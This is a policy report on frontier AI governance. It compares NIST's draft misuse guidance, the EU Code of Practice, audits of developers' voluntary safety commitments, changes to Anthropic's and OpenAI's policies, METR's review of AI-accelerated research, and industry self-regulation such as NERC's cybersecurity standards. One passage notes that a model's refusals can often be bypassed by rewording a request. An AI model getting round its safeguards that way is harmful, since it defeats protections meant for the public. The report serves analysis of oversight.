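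Comparing a model with existing tools is sensible. If a search engine finds a dangerous recipe in ten seconds, a chatbot that finds it in five adds little. But the result depends on which tools the developer chooses for the comparison. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with a search engine. Ten developers then release models one after another, and each model raises that chance by one percentage point. Compared with the best tool already available, each model adds only one point, but together they double the attacker's chance to 20%. A fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without AI, would show the total increase.

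NIST may have granted the Forum's request, but it could also plausibly have adopted the term "marginal risk" to be consistent with another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. That agency had already defined the term in a report on models with openly available weights, and the Forum quoted the definition in its letter. NIST also went further than the letter, which had asked it to clarify one practice, and used the term to set the scope of the document.

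Other changes gave developers more discretion. The guidelines became "voluntary guidelines", and organisations could now meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate". The objective on theft became "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". One of the July practices already had a similar qualification, so moving it into the heading changed the emphasis more than the substance. A company that publishes its model weights would have good reason to want the qualification in the heading.

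The second draft is also more detailed, with new appendices on measuring misuse risk and on applying the guidance to chemical, biological and cyber threats, and a new section on what cloud providers, app stores and others should do. A new passage that is unlikely to have pleased developers describes their safeguards as often "brittle", since a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if somebody rewords it.

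Organisations with different aims claimed credit for the revision. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted firmer regulation, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. NIST credited "a variety of stakeholders" without naming them. Werner (2024, since updated) reports in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that more than 70 experts gave feedback, so several of them may well have asked for any given change.

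Responses to requests can be hard to score. For example, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The July draft already described its objectives, though not its practices, as aspirational. In the January draft, NIST added a footnote acknowledging that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. This could be scored as a partial success for SIIA or, more strictly, as a refusal, because the practices themselves have no such label.

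The guidance has apparently never become final. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the close of the second consultation in March 2025 as the latest step. Both drafts relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft appeared.

In comments on NIST's outline for a standard on testing AI, Frontier Model Forum (2025) again asked for attention to marginal risk, advice from specialists such as virologists, and a clear distinction between a model and the product built on it. It also asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, based partly on the Forum's own technical reports. If NIST's eventual text repeats distinctive passages from those reports, the evidence of the Forum's influence will be much stronger than it is for AI 800-1.

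### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign and use to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, but leaves out most of the detail. Developers that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this some other way.

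Drafting began in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaigners and copyright holders. They joined four working groups but did not vote on the text. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

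Two of the measures changed a good deal along the way.

| Measure | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Independent experts assess the risks as appropriate, including before release | Outside assessors examine the model before release unless it qualifies as sufficiently safe | Outside evaluators test the model unless it is as safe as one already assessed, or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified |
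| Risks that every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation | The same four, plus any others the developer identifies through a set process |

The final text is firmer on outside assessment in one way: its exceptions are specific enough to check, whereas the first draft left a lot to the developer's judgement. For example, a developer that claims it could find no evaluator should be able to show that it looked early, perhaps with a public call open for 20 working days. But the exceptions could still excuse many models, particularly if developers are generous in comparing them with earlier ones.

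The list of risks became shorter. By March 2025 the drafters had moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a second list, which developers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act called this dangerous and undemocratic. The final text partly reversed the change. Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they don't have to conclude that their model poses one. The drafters also removed the separate entry for automated AI research, though it is still among the capabilities developers should take into account.

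The Code's rules on incident reporting became more precise than the law behind them. The Act tells developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The final Code gives them two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Developers would find these fixed deadlines harder to dispute than the Act's wording.

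Two organisations that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. Developers could attend separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments. When the Commission set up the process, it explained that the Code was mainly addressed to developers, which is a reasonable argument for consulting them separately. It also promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. The minutes let other participants see what developers had asked for, but did not give them an hour to question the chairs.

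Comparing the drafts can't settle whether the workshops mattered. There is no complete public file of comments on the Code like the one NIST kept in 2013, so outsiders depend on what each organisation chose to release. Other pressures included the US government, which urged the Commission to drop the Code in April 2025, and the Commission's own effort to simplify EU rules on technology. There was also a respectable technical reason to narrow the list to a few risks, since tests for help with cyberattacks were better than tests for a general-purpose model's effect on discrimination across a whole society.

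Developers' reactions are a little more evidence of how much influence they had. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially on copyright. If developers had controlled the drafting, they would probably have removed outside assessment, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. But many signed, so they evidently found the Code tolerable, or at least preferable to proving compliance without it.

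### Who sits on the European standards committee

The Code is a stopgap until formal European standards exist. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Once the Commission has cited a standard from this committee in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. The committee's work for the Act mostly concerns high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, rather than frontier models as such.

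In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of the committee's members. Of the 143 people it identified, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9%, about 13 people, represented civil society. The rest came from places such as universities and public bodies. American technology companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, held several of the corporate seats.

These figures are useful evidence about balance, but they combine companies and consultancies under "industry", which is not one interest group. A hospital supplier that uses AI and a developer that sells it may want opposite things, and a consultant may work for either. If they were all one group, their 55% share would be well above ANSI's one-third cap for committees that write safety standards. A count that separated sellers from buyers would be more informative.

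Membership counts are also only an indirect guide to the committee's decisions. Experts draft the text in working groups, mostly by consensus, and national standards bodies later vote on it, with votes weighted by country. Certain European associations for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses can take part and comment, but have no vote. Thirteen civil society members who attend and write well could therefore have more influence on the draft than their number suggests, but hardly any on the final vote.

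A researcher who counted seats would have missed the clearest case of industry influence in the CSF's record. NIST had no committee, so Hogan Lovells had no seat or vote, but its group still supplied nine of the ten privacy measures. It would be more useful to know who drafted each section, who attended the meetings where it changed, and whose comments the editors accepted.

A low count for civil society does show that few people were there to object. Companies can pay an engineer to spend a year on a standard, while a charity may have only one policy officer for all of EU technology law. When nobody in a working group speaks for the people a system will be used to judge, the group may weaken a requirement unintentionally.

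There is still a good case for having many companies on the committee. Drafters need their technical knowledge to write a standard that can be put into practice. Companies that will buy AI systems also need a say, because they often bear the losses when a product fails. The complaint about developers' influence is a stronger argument for paying other people to attend than for excluding the companies' engineers.

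In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The committee missed that date, and its chair expected the work to continue into 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would complete the most delayed drafts, and a standard could go straight to publication if it passed the first national vote. Going straight to publication saves months but removes one opportunity for outsiders to object.

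Delay can benefit the companies a standard will cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Their lateness doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose. Simcoe found that commercial participation slowed internet standards, but JTC 21 also had to turn a new law on fundamental rights into technical requirements, which no committee had done before. Telling whether participants obstructed the work or the work was simply difficult would require dated records of who objected to what, which CEN and CENELEC do not publish.

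### Which passages moved most

Requirements that protect people outside the company were weakened the most. NIST replaced limits on the use of personal data with a set of internal processes, and the drafters of the EU Code took discrimination off the compulsory list, then restored part of what they had removed. In both cases the requirement would have burdened companies and mainly benefited other people.

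Security provisions that protect the company itself often became more demanding, sometimes in the same revision. Between October 2013 and February 2014, NIST added subcategories on managing known flaws and on keeping executives informed during a recovery, as Hogan Lovells also noted, while it was dismantling the privacy appendix. Even so, an organisation could record a newly found flaw as an accepted risk instead of fixing it.

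The most serious risks of frontier AI don't fully fit this pattern. A biological attack would mostly hurt people outside the company, but biological risk stayed on the EU's compulsory list throughout and gained a long appendix in AI 800-1. Governments have their own reasons to care about such attacks, and developers have said publicly that they care too, whereas privacy and discrimination had less powerful supporters.

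Later drafts mostly added qualifying phrases. Version 1.0 of the CSF gained "may consider", and AI 800-1 gained "voluntary" and "deem appropriate". Most such additions are too small to provoke a public argument, but they affect whether a developer could ever fail to meet the standard. The EU Code is the main exception. Its exemptions from outside assessment became more specific, and its reporting deadlines are numerical. Independent experts drafted it with the backing of a binding law, so developers who disliked the text could not simply choose to have no code.

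Three texts are too few to establish a rule, and the privacy appendix attracts attention partly because industry won so clearly. The American committee writing a frontier AI standard at INCITS could provide a better test. It must respond in writing to objections it rejects, which neither NIST nor the drafters of the EU Code had to do. If the committee published those responses alongside its drafts, researchers could see which requests succeeded and why others failed.

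## Audits of AI developers' voluntary promises

AI developers have made many safety promises that nobody can enforce, and researchers have checked some of them. These checks are the closest thing to a trial of a voluntary frontier AI standard, because they examine what the companies it would cover did after agreeing to written commitments.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate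 change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the 16 companies had done all this. It divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. The promise on model weights, for example, became three indicators, covering cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The researchers then searched for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

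The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's guidance may have helped its members, but they had probably also invested the most in safety before they signed the commitments. Nobody scored the companies' conduct before July 2023, so the audit cannot show whether the promises changed it.

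Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above two-thirds.) Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

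Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that don't make models for generating sound or images received the points automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%. All 16 companies also received a point for joining an information-sharing forum just because they belonged to NIST's AI consortium.

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. A company that guards its weights very well scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, while another may get full marks for an impressive description of defences it barely maintains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments involved a promise to publish anything, and that too much detail about security could help a thief. But they argue that because at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security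 indicator, the others could probably disclose more without harm.

It is also unclear how much the companies had promised. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any available at the time. A signatory that had not built such a model could argue that most of its promises had not yet taken effect.

Given the same evidence, the two scorers at first agreed on only 76% of the 480 decisions. Two people answering at random, each saying "yes" 53% of the time, would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues identify ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. For example, one promise was to work on "protecting children". Meta received the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers had to decide for themselves how much was enough, a threshold that the drafters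 of a standard should have set.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them.

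Signatories promised to publish their policies by a set date, so the first part of this promise was easy to check online. METR's inventory contains twelve policies, while the promise had 20 signatories. xAI published only a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline too. xAI published the policy in August.

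Judging the quality of the frameworks takes more work. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had set no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate and no clear capability threshold for pausing development. SaferAI favours quantitative risk management, so policies that quantify risk score higher on its criteria. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve policies would still score only 52%, so a standard that merely codified current industry practice could not score higher than that on these criteria.

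The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses AI companies on more than their promises in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts decided the grades from public information and the companies' survey answers. The table gives the results for the four highest-ranked companies.

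| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

Anthropic received an overall grade of C+ on the AI Safety Index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The three that failed and Alibaba had not answered the survey, so it is hard to tell whether they lost marks because they do less about safety or because the graders knew less about them. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit how it develops models, which users can download and modify. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely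 any particular model performs.

The White House audit and the index have only four companies in common. Both rank these in the same order, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap the top two places. Their ratings of how good the companies are differ much more. Meta scored 67% in the White House audit but received no grade above a C- in the index. Wang and colleagues awarded a point if there was evidence of a practice, while the index's experts judged whether the practice was adequate for the danger. The experts' grades for existential safety are low partly because they think that danger is large.

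All these graders found large differences between companies and too little public information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including European law and British government testing. It presents one analyst's judgement that voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design of the six.

### Developers that rewrote their own policies

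A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development. Changes to Anthropic's policy are the easiest to trace, because the company was the first to publish one and has kept the old versions online.

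Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Its models were then at ASL-2. The company promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would understand the next level of danger before its models approached it. In October 2024 it revised the policy so that the levels described sets of safeguards rather than models, and the new version no longer included the promise. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

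Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that Anthropic had abandoned one of its earliest promises with little public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic also pointed out that the newer policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete notes that the original promise included detailed tests to give warning of those thresholds, and the newer policy had none. Anthropic's main list of revisions did not highlight the change, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

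Anthropic may well have been right that its 2023 scheme was unworkable, since it had promised to describe safeguards for models that nobody had yet seen. But the promise was meant to constrain the company specifically when its first ASL-3 model arrived, and the company removed it seven months before then.

The second change was larger. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a much narrower commitment. According to TIME, the company would now consider a delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were continuing development. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, who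 had seen a draft, thought the change understandable but feared that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

The same revision committed Anthropic to publish regular risk reports. Anthropic thus replaced a promise about its actions with a promise of disclosure, which is easier for outsiders to check but does not by itself restrict what the company does.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

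Some policies contain a clause that allows the developer to relax its rules if a competitor takes fewer precautions. Before April 2025, OpenAI's policy allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or below. In that month's revision, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, satisfy itself that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause.

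There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a competitor sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, most attackers will use that one, and the careful developer will lose customers because of its safeguards while preventing very few attacks. It might do more good by staying in business.

The developer itself decides whether the clause applies, by judging whether a competitor's model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are comparable. It gains commercially if it finds that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are not comparable. If ten developers all have the clause, the least careful of them can loosen the rules for everyone. One company might lower its safeguards a little because of a reckless newcomer, and a third might then cite that change as a reason to lower its own. OpenAI's conditions limit this somewhat. A journalist could check whether OpenAI had announced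 an adjustment, but could hardly check whether overall risk had "meaningfully" increased.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had set a threshold for this in its policy, which Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

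Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but did not reveal how close that estimate was to two.

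In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of that threshold among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report.

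METR published its findings on the speed of research the same day. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. One of the main measurements, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, an estimate it called subjective.

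Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

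The redactions make at least one important dispute impossible to settle in public. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the benchmark scores fit a speed-up of only about 1.4, because one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run that would have produced a one-off jump. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic had not redacted. Shlegeris may be right, but readers have to rely on METR because they cannot see the redacted evidence.

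An outsider with only the public documents would have known much less.

| Question | Public documents in August 2026 | What METR could add |
|---|---|---|
| How close was Anthropic to its threshold? | Below a factor of two | A leading indicator at 1.97, and the company's private doubts |
| Was progress still accelerating? | Scores of released models, which could fit a single jump at Mythos | Scores of later unreleased models, which made a lasting change more plausible |
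| Was AI the cause? | Claude wrote most of the company's new code | Training records, staff surveys and about 15 interviews |

An audit like the one of the White House commitments would probably have given Anthropic a full score here, because the company had a threshold, had tested itself against it and had published the result. Five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. METR's work may have contributed to the disclosure, but so may the company's lawyers, since investors can sue over false statements in such a filing.

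Even METR saw only what Anthropic chose to provide. The company withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The terms have varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let the company veto publication, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

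Outside review has also changed what a developer published. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and expected the company to amend the public version. As long as access is voluntary, the companies that grant the most access will tend to attract the best-informed criticism, which gives the others a reason to refuse it.

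### Which failures a consensus standard would cure

Some promises, such as the one on protecting children, are too vague to test. A consensus standard could fix this, because a committee can define the terms and specify what evidence counts. Wang and colleagues recommend this for future commitments. But agreement among many parties doesn't guarantee precision. A frontier AI committee could loosen thresholds, much as NIST loosened its privacy appendix.

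A standard would help less when companies make clear promises and then break them. Anyone could see that xAI had missed its deadline, and the company still took another three months. A standard can require a developer to keep records and show them to an assessor, who could then at least tell whether a company has poor security or just doesn't disclose its security practices. Somebody still has to do the assessing and penalise failure, and the auditors promised under the Joint Commitment will report to the companies' own boards.

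The strongest argument for a formal standard is that developers can change their own promises before those promises take effect. Anthropic could edit its own document to drop its promise to define ASL-4. If the promise had been part of a standard governed by the American National Standards Institute's rules, the company would have had to persuade a committee on which developers were a minority. If the 2023 scheme was unworkable, the committee might have taken a year or more to agree to the change. Because the standard would be voluntary, Anthropic could also have stopped following it, but it would then have had to stop claiming that it complied. Customers and journalists would notice that sooner than they would notice a marked-up copy of the document on a website.

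A common standard would also give developers less excuse to invoke the clauses about rivals, if those rivals adopt it too. But one large developer that stayed out could still give all the others a reason to leave.

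## Case studies of industry rule-writing under government oversight

Anthropic could drop its promise to define ASL-4 because nobody outside the company had to agree. In several other American industries, companies help write the rules but cannot change them alone, because a government agency approves the rules or can step in if they prove too weak. Some of these arrangements are old enough to have a record of both failures and successes.

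### Four bodies compared

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the electric grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the same plants separately. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), also under the SEC, to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

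| | FINRA | NERC | INPO | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | Its staff, with advice from industry committees | Teams of industry experts; companies and others then vote | Its staff and experts from member companies | Its staff, under a five-member board with exactly two accountants |
| Who approves? | The SEC | FERC | INPO itself | The SEC |
| Is membership compulsory? | Yes, for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Yes, for companies that own, operate or use the main grid | No, but every operator of a commercial reactor belongs | Yes, for firms that audit listed companies |
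| Who inspects? | FINRA, and sometimes the SEC | Regional bodies under NERC, and sometimes FERC | INPO staff with engineers from other plants; the NRC separately | The PCAOB, every year for the largest firms |
| What does a breach cost? | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Fines, which the 2005 law capped at $1 million per violation per day | A poor grade, dearer insurance and pressure from other chief executives | Fines, or loss of the right to audit listed companies |

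Until 2002 the accounting profession wrote its own audit standards, and the large firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review within weeks of Enron's collapse. Enron was an energy company whose false accounts Andersen had approved. It had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Congress then gave responsibility for audit standards to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The new board adopted the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure in 2003, and some were still in force 20 years later, which shows that transferring rule-writing away from an industry does not necessarily produce new rules quickly.

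In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many popular Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which the SEC had overseen for more than 50 years. The SEC investigated, and in 1996 it censured the association for failing to police its dealers. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Government oversight corrected the problem, but only after outsiders had found it using price data, and outsiders have much less data about how frontier developers test their models.

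INPO is the closest of the four to a voluntary scheme. Its grades are confidential, and no agency approves its standards. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's president resigned. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers the regulator in the background essential to INPO's influence. The case fits the economic models in which self-regulators work harder when a government can take over.

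These four cases may mislead, because writers mostly study bodies that lasted. If nine out of ten surviving industry bodies were backed by a regulator, but so were nine out of ten that failed, the regulator would have made no difference to survival. Nobody has a complete list of the failures to compare with the survivors.

Success is also hard to attribute. The average American reactor had several unplanned shutdowns a year around 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves some credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. There is no similar country that went without an INPO over the same years to compare against. NERC's early cybersecurity rules are more useful evidence in one respect, because someone measured their failure.

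### The utilities that reported no critical assets

The grid's first cybersecurity standard was voluntary, and companies certified their own compliance. Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Reacts to Grid Cyber Security Threats* (2009) explains that Congress made reliability standards compulsory through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. According to FERC, eight new standards replaced the voluntary one in June 2006, and NERC submitted them for approval that August. FERC approved them in January 2008.

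The first standard, CIP-002, determined how much the others required. A company used a "risk-based assessment" of its own design to decide which of its power plants, substations and control centres were critical assets. It then listed the computers essential to running them, called critical cyber assets. The detailed rules on passwords, staff training, physical locks and recovery plans applied to the computers on that list, so a company with an empty list had almost nothing to do.

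NERC defined a critical asset as one whose loss or damage "would affect the reliability or operability" of the main grid. But each company decided whether its own assets met that definition, and classifying one as critical led to years of expense.

In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry about a survey covering the second half of 2008. His letter, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), gives the share of companies that reported at least one asset. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

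| Companies | Type of asset | Reported at least one | Reported none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate companies that responded | Critical asset | 31% | 69% |
| All separate companies that responded | Critical cyber asset | 23% | 77% |
| Owners and operators of power plants | Critical asset | 29% | 71% |
| Owners of transmission lines | Critical asset | Under 63% | Over 37% |

The 69% is less damning than it looks, because Assante had expected most of the smaller companies registered with NERC to own nothing of high priority. The figures also count companies rather than power, so they don't measure what share of the grid went unprotected. Assante was more worried about the owners of power plants and transmission lines. More than a third of transmission owners had apparently concluded that they could lose any of their equipment without affecting the reliability of the grid.

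Assante traced part of the problem to engineers' habit of designing the grid to survive the failure of its most important single component. An engineer at a company with five power plants can therefore consider each plant separately, conclude that the grid would cope without it, and report no critical assets. That reasoning works for storms and worn-out parts, but an attacker on a network can switch off all five plants at once or operate them in ways that damage other equipment.

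He suspected that some companies had begun by assuming nothing was critical and then added items to the list. He suggested starting with everything on the list and removing an item only after showing it was not critical. Both methods should produce the same list if the analysis is perfect. If it is hasty, starting with an empty list leaves equipment unprotected, while starting with a full one wastes some money.

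The letter contains no accusation of cheating, and the survey results can't be used to tell honest mistakes from self-serving ones. NERC asked companies to look again, planned to review many of those that had reported no critical assets, and offered online seminars. Its regional bodies would begin audits in July 2009, but an auditor could do little about a short list of critical assets if the company had followed its own method. Jon Wellinghoff, FERC's chairman, told Congress that the results were "of significant concern". *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter* (Wellinghoff, 2009) notes that when the commission approved the standards, it had noticed that they left companies significant discretion.

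The lasting remedy was to stop letting companies decide which of their facilities were critical. In February 2011 NERC asked FERC to approve a fourth version of the standards, which, according to FERC, replaced the companies' own assessments with seventeen uniform criteria. Power plants that could generate 1,500 megawatts or more counted as critical, for example, as did transmission equipment running at 500 kilovolts or more. NERC (2011) called these "bright-line criteria" in its answers to some of FERC's questions that May. An inspector could check the power plant criterion against a plant's published capacity.

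FERC had also wanted outsiders to review companies' lists. The ISO/RTO Council (2011), which represents regional grid operators, wrote that FERC had agreed to keep any such review limited and to protect the reviewers from liability. It also wrote that FERC regarded the fourth version as an "interim step". FERC approved that version in April 2012, but it never took effect because a fifth version replaced it first. The fifth version, in force since July 2016, classifies the grid's computer systems as high, medium or low impact and requires some protection even for low-impact systems.

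Fixed criteria also have drawbacks. A 1,499-megawatt plant is hardly less important than a 1,500-megawatt one. Some owners of large plants later divided their control networks so that no single system could affect 1,500 megawatts, which does at least limit what one intruder can do.

NERC had compulsory membership, inspectors and the power to fine companies $1 million a day, but its cybersecurity standards let each company decide which of its cyber assets were critical. A company that listed none was exempt from most of the requirements. A frontier AI standard could have the same fault if each developer decides whether its model is dangerous enough for the strict rules to apply.

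### RAND's four elements

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked for patterns across more cases. The study, from the research organisation RAND, examined seven American regimes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and added interviews and a review of earlier research. It concludes that a regime needs four elements:

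- leadership and institutional capacity, meaning the authority, money and expertise to run it;
- security requirements;
- ways to verify compliance, such as audits and reporting duties;
- ways to enforce it, such as penalties or the loss of a benefit.

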